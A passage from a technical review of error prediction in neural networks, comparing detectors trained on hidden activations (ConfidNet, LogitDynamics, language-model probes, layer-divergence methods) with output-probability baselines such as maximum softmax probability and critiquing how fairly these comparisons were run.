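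### Why detecting ambiguity is not the same as identifying errors

Even a perfect measure of ambiguity has limited power to predict errors. Suppose that, for a group of images, the correct label is class A with probability 0.6 and class B with probability 0.4, and nothing in any image indicates which it will be. The best classifier always predicts A and is wrong 40% of the time. Let $E$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For every image $x$ in the group,

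$$P(E = 1 \mid x) = 0.4$$

Errors are therefore independent of $x$ and of any score $s(x)$ computed from it. The score has the same distribution for wrong and right predictions, so its AUROC within the group is 0.5. The same is true of internal measures, because the network computes its hidden representations from $x$.

A score can still help when some images are more ambiguous than others, as in the earlier example of 80 clear images and 20 whose labels were equally likely to be either class.

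A score can do slightly better on a real network, because the network sometimes picks the less likely class. If it predicts B for a fifth of the images in the group where A has a probability of 0.6, those predictions are wrong 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the predictions of A. A score that perfectly identified the predictions of B would raise the AUROC within the group from 0.5 to about 0.57. But anyone with such a score could change those predictions to A, which would make the classifier more accurate and remove the score's advantage.

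The limit applies only if the input doesn't determine the label. People may disagree about a small photograph of an animal because they overlook a detail that a network can use. In CIFAR-10H, the networks were almost always right on the images where only people disagreed, which suggests that people did overlook such details or that many of the dissenting votes were mistakes.

Ambiguity can make errors less likely if several answers are acceptable. A photograph of a cat and a dog would be easier to classify if either label counted as correct. The same can be true of ambiguous questions to language models. On one dataset in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the ambiguous questions were the easy ones because both "yes" and "no" counted as correct. In the same paper, an error predictor based on the variety of a model's answers gave one ambiguous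 question a 73.8% chance of error, because the predictor associated variety with mistakes. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where a model answers an unclear question confidently using only one interpretation, and its uncertainty is lower than for wrong answers.

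## Error predictors trained on hidden activations

Most of the internal measures so far use a hand-designed formula, such as a distance or a count of disagreements. A trained error predictor instead learns from examples which hidden activations accompany mistakes. In principle, the best such predictor would be at least as good as any output-based measure, but the one Dadalto and colleagues trained was much worse than MSP, so the training method and data matter a lot.

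### Training a second model

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its predictions and errors stay the same.
2. Run it on labelled inputs and store the activations $h$ from one or more layers.
3. Mark each prediction as wrong ($e=1$) or right ($e=0$).
4. Train a second model to predict $e$ from $h$.
5. Measure how well the second model ranks errors on inputs that neither model has trained on.

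The simplest choice for the second model is a linear probe, which learns one weight for each activation and an offset $b$:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For example, if the weights are 2 and −1 and the offset is −3, activations of (3, 1) give an error probability of 0.88, and activations of (1, 2) give 0.05.

The labelled inputs in step 2 can be the classifier's own training images or new images. The training images are plentiful, but the classifier gets nearly all of them right. It makes more errors on new images, but someone has to label them, and the classifier can't also train on them.

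### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed ConfidNet, an early detector of this kind, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. ConfidNet is a small five-layer network that takes the classifier's last hidden representation as input. It predicts the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, rather than whether the classifier is wrong.

Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. MSP is 0.7 whatever the image shows, but the true-class probability is 0.7 if the image shows a cat and 0.2 if it shows a dog. The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the activations. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the actual value. Corbière and colleagues then copy the classifier's earlier layers and train the copy further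 together with ConfidNet, leaving the original classifier unchanged.

A true-class probability above 1/2 means the prediction is right, and one below $1/K$, with $K$ classes, means it is wrong. Between these limits, a wrong prediction can have a higher true-class probability than a correct one. With three classes, for example, a correct prediction with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has a true-class probability of 0.40, while a wrong one with probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) has 0.45 if the second class is the true one. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between correct and wrong predictions in practice, but that result is for the actual true-class probability, which can't be computed without the correct label, rather than ConfidNet's estimate of it.

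A short derivation shows where ConfidNet could improve on the output. Let $P(c\mid h)$ be the share of images with hidden representation $h$ that belong to class $c$. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average true-class probability over those images:

$$\hat c(h) = \sum_c P(c\mid h)\,p_c$$

If the classifier's probabilities are correct, then $P(c\mid h) = p_c$ and ConfidNet's estimate is $\sum_c p_c^2$. This equals 1 minus the Gini score, which can be computed from the output alone. ConfidNet can therefore add information only where the hidden representation contains evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

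The table compares ConfidNet with MSP and the trust score on the same predictions. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPR with errors as positives. On CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, the network classifies every pixel.

| Dataset | MSP | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 / 0.377 | 0.975 / 0.522 | 0.978 / 0.574 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 / 0.351 | 0.982 / 0.359 | 0.988 / 0.459 |
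| SVHN | 0.932 / 0.482 | 0.922 / 0.433 | 0.934 / 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 / 0.454 | 0.885 / 0.381 | 0.921 / 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 / 0.720 | 0.842 / 0.668 | 0.863 / 0.737 |
| CamVid | 0.844 / 0.485 | 0.683 / 0.204 | 0.850 / 0.505 |

ConfidNet was best in every row of the results table, but its AUROC was at most 0.7 points above MSP's. AUPR improved by 10 to 20 points on MNIST and by 2 to 5 points elsewhere. The comparison does not include an error predictor trained on the output probabilities, so part of the gain could come from the extra round of training rather than the activations.

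### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes for an error predictor to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tested whether new images would help by withholding a tenth of the training data from the classifier and training ConfidNet on it. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, AUPR fell from 0.573 to 0.334. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so the 6,000 withheld images contained fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-10, AUPR fell slightly, from 0.499 to 0.489. On CIFAR-100, it rose slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739, because the withheld images gave ConfidNet about 1,700 errors to learn from. The classifier was 66.0% accurate on those images, compared with 95.6% on its training images.

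More activations make the shortage worse. A linear probe on 1,000 activations can almost always fit any labelling of 1,000 images perfectly, even a random one. It can therefore separate all the errors in its training data from the correct predictions and still fail on new images.

Predicting the true-class probability reduces this problem, because every image then provides a graded target. Correct predictions made with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 have different targets under this scheme, but the same binary error label, $e=0$. On CIFAR-10, training on the true-class probability gave an AUPR of 0.499, compared with 0.480 for training on the binary labels.

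With unlimited data, right and wrong labels would be a better training target than the true-class probability. The best estimate of $e$ is the probability of an error, which ranks predictions as well as any score can. Ranking by the best estimate of the true-class probability can give a different order. For example, if the classifier's probabilities are correct, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a 40% chance of error, but ConfidNet's ideal scores for them are 0.52 and 0.44.

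*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which develops ConfidNet further, reports that adding layers to this detector left its performance unchanged.

### Class competition in a Vision Transformer

In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) give the detector a summary of how the leading classes change from layer to layer. Their classifier is a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them in a stack of blocks. One vector in each block summarizes the whole image, and the last of these vectors determines the class.

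The method first attaches a linear head, a single layer of weights, to each of the last $L$ blocks and trains it to predict the true class while the classifier stays frozen. It then computes two kinds of features for each image:

- **Logits.** Each head supplies its logit for the classifier's predicted class and its logits for the $K$ strongest competitors. The classifier's own output supplies the same $K+1$ numbers. With 12 heads and five competitors, this makes $13 \times 6 = 78$ numbers.
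- **Instability.** Seven statistics describe how the leading classes change. They include how often the top class switches, how many different classes reach the top, and how late the final class takes the lead for good.

Suppose the top class is dog, cat, dog and cat at four heads, and the final output is cat. The top class changes at three of the four steps, so the switch rate is 0.75. Cat is the top class at three of the five positions. It stays the top class from the fourth position onward, which gives a commitment depth of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Commitment depth resembles Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth, but uses linear heads instead of nearest neighbours.

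A linear classifier then learns to predict errors from all these features. The table gives AUPR with errors as the positive class. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The ACT-ViT detector applies a small transformer to activations from many layers at once.

| Score | Learns from error labels | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
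| Entropy | No | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Logit margin | No | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Largest output logits | Yes | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Linear probe on activations | Yes | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| ACT-ViT | Yes | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Mahalanobis distances | Yes | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| LogitDynamics | Yes | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The fairest baseline is the linear classifier that uses only the largest output logits, because it is trained on the same error labels. On ImageNet, it improved on entropy by 3.3 points, and LogitDynamics added another 3.6. So about half of the total gain over entropy came without using hidden layers. On Places365, using hidden layers brought no further gain.

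Beigelman and Freiman report that their detector leads the next-best method by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, but they overlook the logit margin, which it leads by 2.3. Based on their description of the data split, the training set contained only about 130 errors and the test set about 100. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so a lead of this size could be due to chance.

The ImageNet result is stronger evidence because it used about 1,300 errors for training and 1,500 for testing. But the linear heads also trained on the true labels of another 34,000 images, and the output baseline did not benefit from these labels. Training a single new head on the last block with the same images would show how much of the gain came from the extra labels. The experiments allowed this setting among many others, but the published results don't list it separately.

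The three detectors that use activations or distances directly all did worse than entropy, which needs no error labels. Turning the activations into class scores beforehand seems to have made them much easier to learn from.

The instability statistics, which measure disagreement between layers, contributed little to the result. Adding them to the layer logits lowered AUPR by an average of 1.1 points when training and test images came from the same dataset, but raised it by 1.6 points when the images came from different datasets. The statistics may therefore make a detector less dependent on one dataset.

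LogitDynamics also lost less performance than the other methods when Beigelman and Freiman trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. But they trained new linear heads for these tests on labelled images from the target dataset. Anyone with those labels could also mark the classifier's errors on that dataset and retrain the detector.

### Activations as signals

A much larger advantage over MSP appears in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026). The method records activations at five points in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. It treats the activations at each point as a signal, like a sound recording, and computes three descriptions of it:

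- a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strong each frequency is in successive parts of the signal
- a wavelet transform, which measures variation at several scales
- four statistics of the activations (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis)

Together these give 112 numbers for each point. A recurrent network processes the five sets in order, one step at a time, and estimates the probability of an error. It trains first on ordinary mistakes, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally on images altered by an attack.

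Arunan J reports an AUROC of 79.0 ± 25.3% for the detector, compared with 50.5% for MSP, 50.2% for an ensemble and 52.9% for a score computed from the logits. These baselines are close to chance, which is the first reason to doubt the comparison. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 93% for MSP, and Corbière and colleagues measured 91.5%. Even the small network of Font and colleagues, which misclassified two-fifths of the images, had an MSP AUROC of 71%. Differences between the networks are unlikely to explain the gap. A fault in the evaluation is more plausible, although the cause is unknown.

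The second reason is the spread across the three training runs, which differed only in their random seed and scored AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. Their standard deviation is 25.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 14.6. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from 16% to 142%. An AUROC can't exceed 100%, so the interval is only a rough guide, but it easily includes 50%, the score expected by chance. The runs therefore don't establish that the method beats chance on average, though they suggest that training sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails completely.

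Even the successful runs are hard to interpret. They scored about as well as MSP usually does on CIFAR-10. Arunan J also trained and evaluated the detector on mistakes from the validation set, and described no separate test set. The detector had 1.3 million trainable weights and at most a few hundred errors to learn from, so it could have memorised many of those errors.

The central hypothesis is that the frequency content of the activations changes more from layer to layer when the network makes a mistake. This change, called spectral drift, averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions. The difference is statistically significant but only 0.16 standard deviations. If drift were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, it alone would detect errors with an AUROC of about 55%. Removing the Fourier transform from the detector raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%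 in the one run tested, so the detector's good results did not depend on the transform.

### Probing a language model

A probe can be trained to predict from a language model's hidden activations whether the model will answer a question wrongly. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The model answers each question 32 times, and the share of correct answers becomes the probe's target. If 15 of the 32 answers are correct, for instance, the target is 0.47. A linear probe learns to predict this share from the last layer's activations at the final token of the question, before the model has written any answer.

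Output probabilities are harder to use for generated text than for image classification, because one answer can have many wordings. A model that is certain about a squirrel's species may still split its probability between "gray squirrel" and "Eastern gray squirrel", which raises the entropy over tokens. A probe can learn to ignore differences in wording.

### Divergence between layers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compress the activations before training a detector. Their method compares every pair of layers:

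1. Choose a token that matters for the answer, such as the last token or the token that contains the answer itself.
2. Take the activations of each layer at this token and apply a softmax, so that they are positive and sum to 1. Call the result for layer $i$ $p_i$.
3. For each ordered pair of layers, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:
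$$S_{ij} = \sum_k p_i(k)\,\ln\frac{p_i(k)}{p_j(k)}$$
4. If desired, replace each value by $1-e^{-\alpha S_{ij}}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This keeps all values between 0 and 1.
5. Give the whole table of values to gradient-boosted trees, a model that combines many small decision trees, and train it to predict whether the answer is correct.

Suppose two layers have two activations each, and the softmax gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first layer and (0.9, 0.1) for the second. The divergence from the first to the second is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. With $\alpha=1$, step 4 changes these values to 0.40 and 0.31. A model with 32 layers produces $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ values, compared with 4,096 activations in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested.

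The softmax in step 2 runs over hidden units, whereas the untrained confusion metric of Kaya and colleagues compares class probabilities. Hidden units do not correspond to possible answers, so these divergences don't measure disagreement about the answer. For example, a layer that doubled every activation would produce a positive divergence without favouring a different answer. The trees therefore have to learn from labelled examples which patterns of divergence precede mistakes.

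Badash and colleagues compared the KL method with linear probes on tasks including trivia, film reviews, mathematics and multiple-choice exams. The table gives the average difference in AUPR, in percentage points. A positive number means the KL method had the higher average.

| Model | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
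| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

In all three models, the KL method did slightly worse than the probe on familiar tasks and slightly better on new ones. A plausible reason is that its smaller set of features leaves less room to learn details of one dataset. The KL method also had a slightly higher average AUPR than the probe (0.820 compared with 0.800) when the detectors were trained on the full Qwen3-14B and tested on a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

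The reported gains in the quality of the probabilities are harder to accept. Badash and colleagues measure this quality as 1 minus the mean squared error, so a detector that always output 0.5 would score 0.75. In the test with the compressed model, the KL method averaged 0.37 and the probe 0.32. By that definition, both did much worse than a constant output of 0.5, so an advantage for either one means little.

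The main comparison omits entropy and the margin between the top two answers, on the grounds that such measures are brittle and don't use internal signals. An appendix compares the KL method with LOS-Net, a detector that learns from the model's output probabilities. The KL method had the higher AUPR in four of six combinations of training and test data. But LOS-Net's score on each test set is identical for all three training sets, which would be very unlikely if LOS-Net had been retrained on each one. These results therefore don't show whether the activations contain more usable information than the output.

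The same appendix compares the method with ACT-ViT, which did better in four of six cases. Oddly, in the KL results, the detector's AUPR on the trivia dataset TriviaQA was higher after training on film reviews (0.71) than after training on TriviaQA itself (0.55).

### What probes add to output probabilities

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes directly with output probabilities, using two older language models. Each question had two possible answers. One method chose the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, and the other chose the answer that a linear probe on the last layer rated more likely to be correct. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right:

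| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ, science questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK, true-or-false statements | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes always did better than the models' outputs. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to calibration rather than to knowledge that the models had but left out of their answers. Most disagreements occurred when the output or the probe was uncertain, and cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare except on CREAK. Liu and colleagues also think that better prompts could change the results considerably, especially on CREAK, where the outputs were close to guessing.

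The probes were trained on many labelled questions, while the models answered without such training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on the labelled answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points. This training also changed the model's hidden layers, so it is a stronger intervention than fitting a new function to the original probabilities. Even so, the result shows that labels alone can account for a large advantage.

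Averaging the linear probe's probabilities with the output probabilities improved on the probe alone in four of six cases, so the output was still useful alongside the probe. For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%.

A recent study reports a much larger gap. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The probes read the activations after a correct or incorrect answer. The table gives AUROC for telling these answers apart:

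| Model | Model's own rating of the answer | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between several answers that the model generates to the same question. Cho and colleagues conclude that the models represent correctness internally but do not express it in their outputs. Three features of the experiment favour the probes, though:

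- **The answers come from the dataset.** The probe judges supplied answers and does not predict the model's own mistakes. Semantic entropy depends on the question, so if it gives the correct and the incorrect answer to a question the same score, it can't tell them apart.
- **The questions target misconceptions.** A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it with confidence, so output-based measures should do worse here than on ordinary questions.
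- **Only the probes learned from labels.** The comparison has no detector that learns from the output probabilities with the same labelled answers.

The probe might also detect a type of answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Cho and colleagues tested simple versions of this possibility. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers. But paraphrasing keeps the content, so if correct answers in the dataset deny a popular belief more often than incorrect ones do, a probe could still use that difference.

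Pushing the activations in the probe's "correct" direction while a model was writing its own answers lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%. Pushing them the other way raised it to 63%, and random directions had no clear effect. The direction therefore has some connection to the model's own mistakes, but this experiment doesn't measure how well the probe would predict them.

### Probes that learn the type of question

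A probe can score well by identifying which questions are hard, without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a test contains 100 geography questions, of which the model gets 10 wrong, and 100 arithmetic questions, of which it gets 50 wrong. A probe that distinguishes only the subject has an AUROC of 0.74 on the whole test, but 0.5 within each subject. In image classification, a probe can similarly score well by identifying the predicted class, since a network gets some classes wrong more often than others. An output baseline trained on error labels could do the same, because the output also contains the predicted class.

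Testing a probe on another dataset removes some of these shortcuts, and performance usually falls sharply. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 on TruthfulQA but averaged 0.69 on three other datasets of factual questions. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.51. On a fourth dataset, which tests whether summaries are faithful to a text, the AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rate unfaithful summaries as more correct than faithful ones.

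Part of this loss comes from fitting the probe to too many activations with too few examples. When Cho and colleagues restricted the probe for GPT-2 to the three directions most closely related to correctness, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA. With 32 directions, its AUROC fell to 0.62. For Qwen2-7B, reducing the activations to five directions also improved transfer to other datasets by 0.10 to 0.14.

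Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on models' right and wrong answers to questions from 16 datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and programming. Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on new questions from their own dataset, with accuracies often between 60% and 80%. Their accuracy on other datasets was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes transferred better between related tasks, and a probe trained on one of the three sets of mathematical word problems often worked on the other two.

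The weight vectors of probes trained on different datasets were also nearly at right angles. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a language model represents several distinct kinds of uncertainty. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so probes with noisy weights would be too, even if they all measured the same kind of uncertainty. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would provide a baseline. If those were also nearly at right angles, the angles between probes from different datasets would be little evidence of how many kinds of uncertainty exist.

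Teplica and colleagues provide some evidence that probes respond to more than the type of question. They erased the subject's name from the model's input, so that a question about a politician's religion was still about religion but no longer about a particular person. They then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time. Largely the same parts brought back both the correct answer and the probe's confidence. The probe was therefore using information about the subject, although this information could reflect how familiar the name is to the model rather than whether the model has retrieved the right fact.

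## Internal and output measures compared under equal conditions

An internal measure can outperform maximum softmax probability (MSP) for reasons unrelated to hidden representations. It may have been trained on error labels that MSP did not use, or the two measures may have been evaluated on different networks, which make different errors.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both scores should rank the predictions of the same frozen network, because a difference in accuracy can change which score looks better. Jaeger and colleagues describe a case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a version of MSP that averages over 50 runs with dropout. But dropout had also made the network more accurate, so the dropout version had the better AURC on both datasets.

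The two scores also need the same labelled data. If an internal measure fits its weights to 1,000 labelled predictions, the output baseline should fit a temperature, or a small model of the output probabilities, to the same 1,000. Each step of the experiment needs its own images. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a network, 2,000 to choose the best point in training, 1,000 to compute class centres, 1,000 to fit combined scores and 1,000 to set thresholds. It used the 10,000 official test images only for the final evaluation. Class centres need separate images because a network's training images tend to lie closer to their class centre than new images do.

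Rounding can weaken the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline without anyone noticing. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a class that leads by 18 logits and one that leads by 25 both get a probability of exactly 1, so MSP can't rank the two predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding on 82% of CIFAR-10 images with a Vision Transformer. MSP had an AUROC of 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. On that network, an internal measure could have an AUROC 0.09 higher than 32-bit MSP without containing any extra information.

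Chance enters through both the test images and the training run. For the test images, a paired bootstrap draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, computes both AUROCs on it and records the difference, then repeats this many times. Pairing helps because two scores usually find the same images difficult. If each AUROC has a standard error of $\sigma$ and their correlation is $r$, the standard error of the difference is

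$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045, compared with 0.014 for independent scores. An advantage of 0.012 would be 2.7 standard errors for the correlated scores and 0.8 for independent ones. The bootstrap doesn't measure differences between training runs, so the experiment also needs several networks trained from different random seeds.

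### How much the output baseline varies

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers, shows how much the performance of MSP varies between networks, though it includes no scores from hidden representations. The best AUROC, 0.885, came from a Vision Transformer. One such network could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with high overall accuracy, could not reach even 95% on any share of the images when MSP was used to select them. An internal measure tested only on that network would be compared with an unusually weak baseline.

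Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, asked whether the logits of such networks contain a better score. Their most successful method subtracts the average logit $\bar z$, divides by the overall size of the logits, and takes the largest result as the confidence:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_c \frac{z_c - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ is chosen using labelled images, and a large $p$ gives the smallest logits almost no effect. In a network with 1,000 classes, suppose the two leading logits for input A are 8 and 7, and the rest are −10. For input B, one logit is 8 and all the others are 0.58. MSP is 0.73 for A and 0.63 for B, so it ranks B as the riskier prediction, even though each of B's other classes has a probability of only 0.04%. With $p=5$, the new confidence is 0.89 for A and 1.00 for B, which reverses the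 ranking.

Cattelan and Silva think many modern networks spread probability over unlikely classes in this way. They suspect that training methods that use soft targets, such as mixup, are the cause, but they have not established this.

The study tested 84 ImageNet classifiers on ten random splits of the images, each with 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for evaluation. For two of the networks, the table gives normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

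| Output score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Difference between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Tuning the temperature for ranking helped EfficientNet far more than tuning it for calibration did, which may partly explain why studies disagree about whether temperature scaling improves ranking. On VGG16, no method gave a meaningful improvement, and some made the ranking worse. Overall, 58 of the 84 networks improved noticeably, and users can keep MSP for the other 26. The normalised logit needed fewer than 500 labelled images to come close to its best result.

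These gains also held on corrupted images. For a ResNet-50 that was 81% accurate on ordinary images, Cattelan and Silva measured what share of mildly corrupted images it could classify while keeping that accuracy. The share was 52.3% with MSP and 58.6% with the normalised logit. An internal measure that beats plain MSP on one of the 58 networks may only be using information already in that network's logits, whether the test images are ordinary or corrupted.

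### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran an early large comparison of internal and output measures in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*. They trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes and used another 266 as unfamiliar data. Under the same training conditions, they compared how well softmax scores, the size of the Jacobian and a Gaussian density in the last hidden layer detected the unseen classes. They did not score the measures on how well they predicted misclassification.

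Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on the classifiers' own failures. Their benchmark covers six datasets and several kinds of distribution shift, with most results averaged over five training runs. The table shows some of these results as AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. Values are comparable only for the same architecture and test data.

| Test data | MSP, convolutional | ConfidNet, convolutional | MSP, Vision Transformer | Mahalanobis, Vision Transformer |
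|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary | 62.3 | 143 | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 290 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 285 | 255 | 222 |
| SVHN with digits missing from training | 132 | 132 | 147 | 124 |

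The Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP on all six ordinary test sets and on every shift that left the correct answer among the known classes, such as added noise or a new breed of a known animal. It usually did better than MSP on images from classes the network had never seen. In those tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ordinary errors and counted every image from a new class as a failure, so the task became recognising unfamiliar images. ConfidNet was close to MSP on most datasets, slightly better on CIFAR-10 and much worse on wildlife photographs.

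The 2022 benchmark includes only these two scores from hidden layers, so it does not test others, such as disagreement between layers. Results for distance-based scores can also depend on the architecture. In the benchmarks for *CORE* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, scores from hidden representations differed more between convolutional networks and transformers than any other kind of score did.

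*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split outside photography, in a system that classifies the spectra of short-lived events in the sky, such as exploding stars. A spectrum records how bright an object is at each wavelength. The system averages the probabilities from six networks to sort spectra into seven classes. It misclassified 456 of 3,396 ordinary test spectra.

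Sasli and colleagues compared an anomaly score with six "classifier-internal" scores, which despite the name use only the networks' output probabilities. The anomaly score comes from gradient-boosted trees that combine 16 other scores. Ten of these are distances and densities, mostly in the hidden representation; four are output-based, and two are hybrids.

| Score | AUROC for errors on ordinary spectra |
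|---|---|
| Highest average probability | 0.895 |
| Margin between the top two classes | 0.890 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.876 |
| Anomaly score | 0.830 |
| Mutual information between the networks | 0.806 |
| Spread of the predicted class's probability | 0.792 |
| Share of networks that disagree | 0.754 |

The best output score beat the anomaly score by 0.065, which is about four standard errors even treating the two scores as independent. However, several spectra can come from the same object, which makes the effective sample smaller. The three scores that measure disagreement between the networks did worse than the anomaly score, so the advantage is limited to confidence in the averaged prediction.

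The ranking changed on 289 spectra from rare kinds of object missing from the training classes. Sasli and colleagues averaged the scores within each family of measures and tested how well each average separated these spectra from ordinary ones. The AUROC was 0.882 for distance, 0.881 for density and 0.718 for output uncertainty. One of the rare objects was a blazar, a galaxy with a bright jet pointing towards Earth. All six networks classified it as a cataclysmic variable, a type of double star, with an average probability of 93%, so neither confidence nor disagreement between the networks could reveal the error.

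The trees were trained to recognise rare objects, not errors, so 0.830 may underestimate what the same 16 scores could do if the trees were trained on misclassified spectra. Sasli and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of score catch largely separate failures, because 72% of the least confident tenth of ordinary spectra fell below the anomaly threshold. But that threshold is the 95th percentile, so only about 5% of all ordinary spectra should exceed it. Among the least confident tenth, 28% did, more than five times the usual share, so the two scores overlap considerably on ordinary data.

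### Does an internal score add anything?

An internal score with a lower AUROC than MSP can still be useful if it finds errors that MSP misses. To test this, an experimenter fits one error predictor to MSP alone and another to MSP and the internal score, using the same labelled predictions. Both then rank new predictions, and a paired confidence interval for the difference in their performance shows whether the second is better.

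An illustrative example has 100 errors and 900 correct predictions. The output score only distinguishes low from high confidence, and two internal scores, W and R, each flag some of the predictions:

| Output confidence | Errors | Correct | Flagged by W | Flagged by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 180 | 28 errors, 18 correct | 63 errors, 162 correct |
| High | 30 | 720 | 12 errors, 72 correct | 3 errors, 72 correct |

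The output score has an AUROC of 0.75. Combining it with W raises this to 0.81, but combining it with R gives no improvement, even though R has a higher AUROC than W on its own (0.70 versus 0.65). R flags 90% of both errors and correct predictions in the low-confidence group and 10% of both in the high-confidence group, so it adds no information once the confidence is known. W flags 40% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions in each group.

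Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found a real score that behaves much like R. Their method changes an image slightly in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it, and records how often the prediction stays the same and how much its confidence changes. The score needs only the network's outputs, but it responds to the same local stretching that input derivatives measure.

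They derived when such a score is redundant. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the change in the logit vector. For the prediction to flip, the leading logit must fall and a rival must rise by at least $\gamma$ in total. That requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

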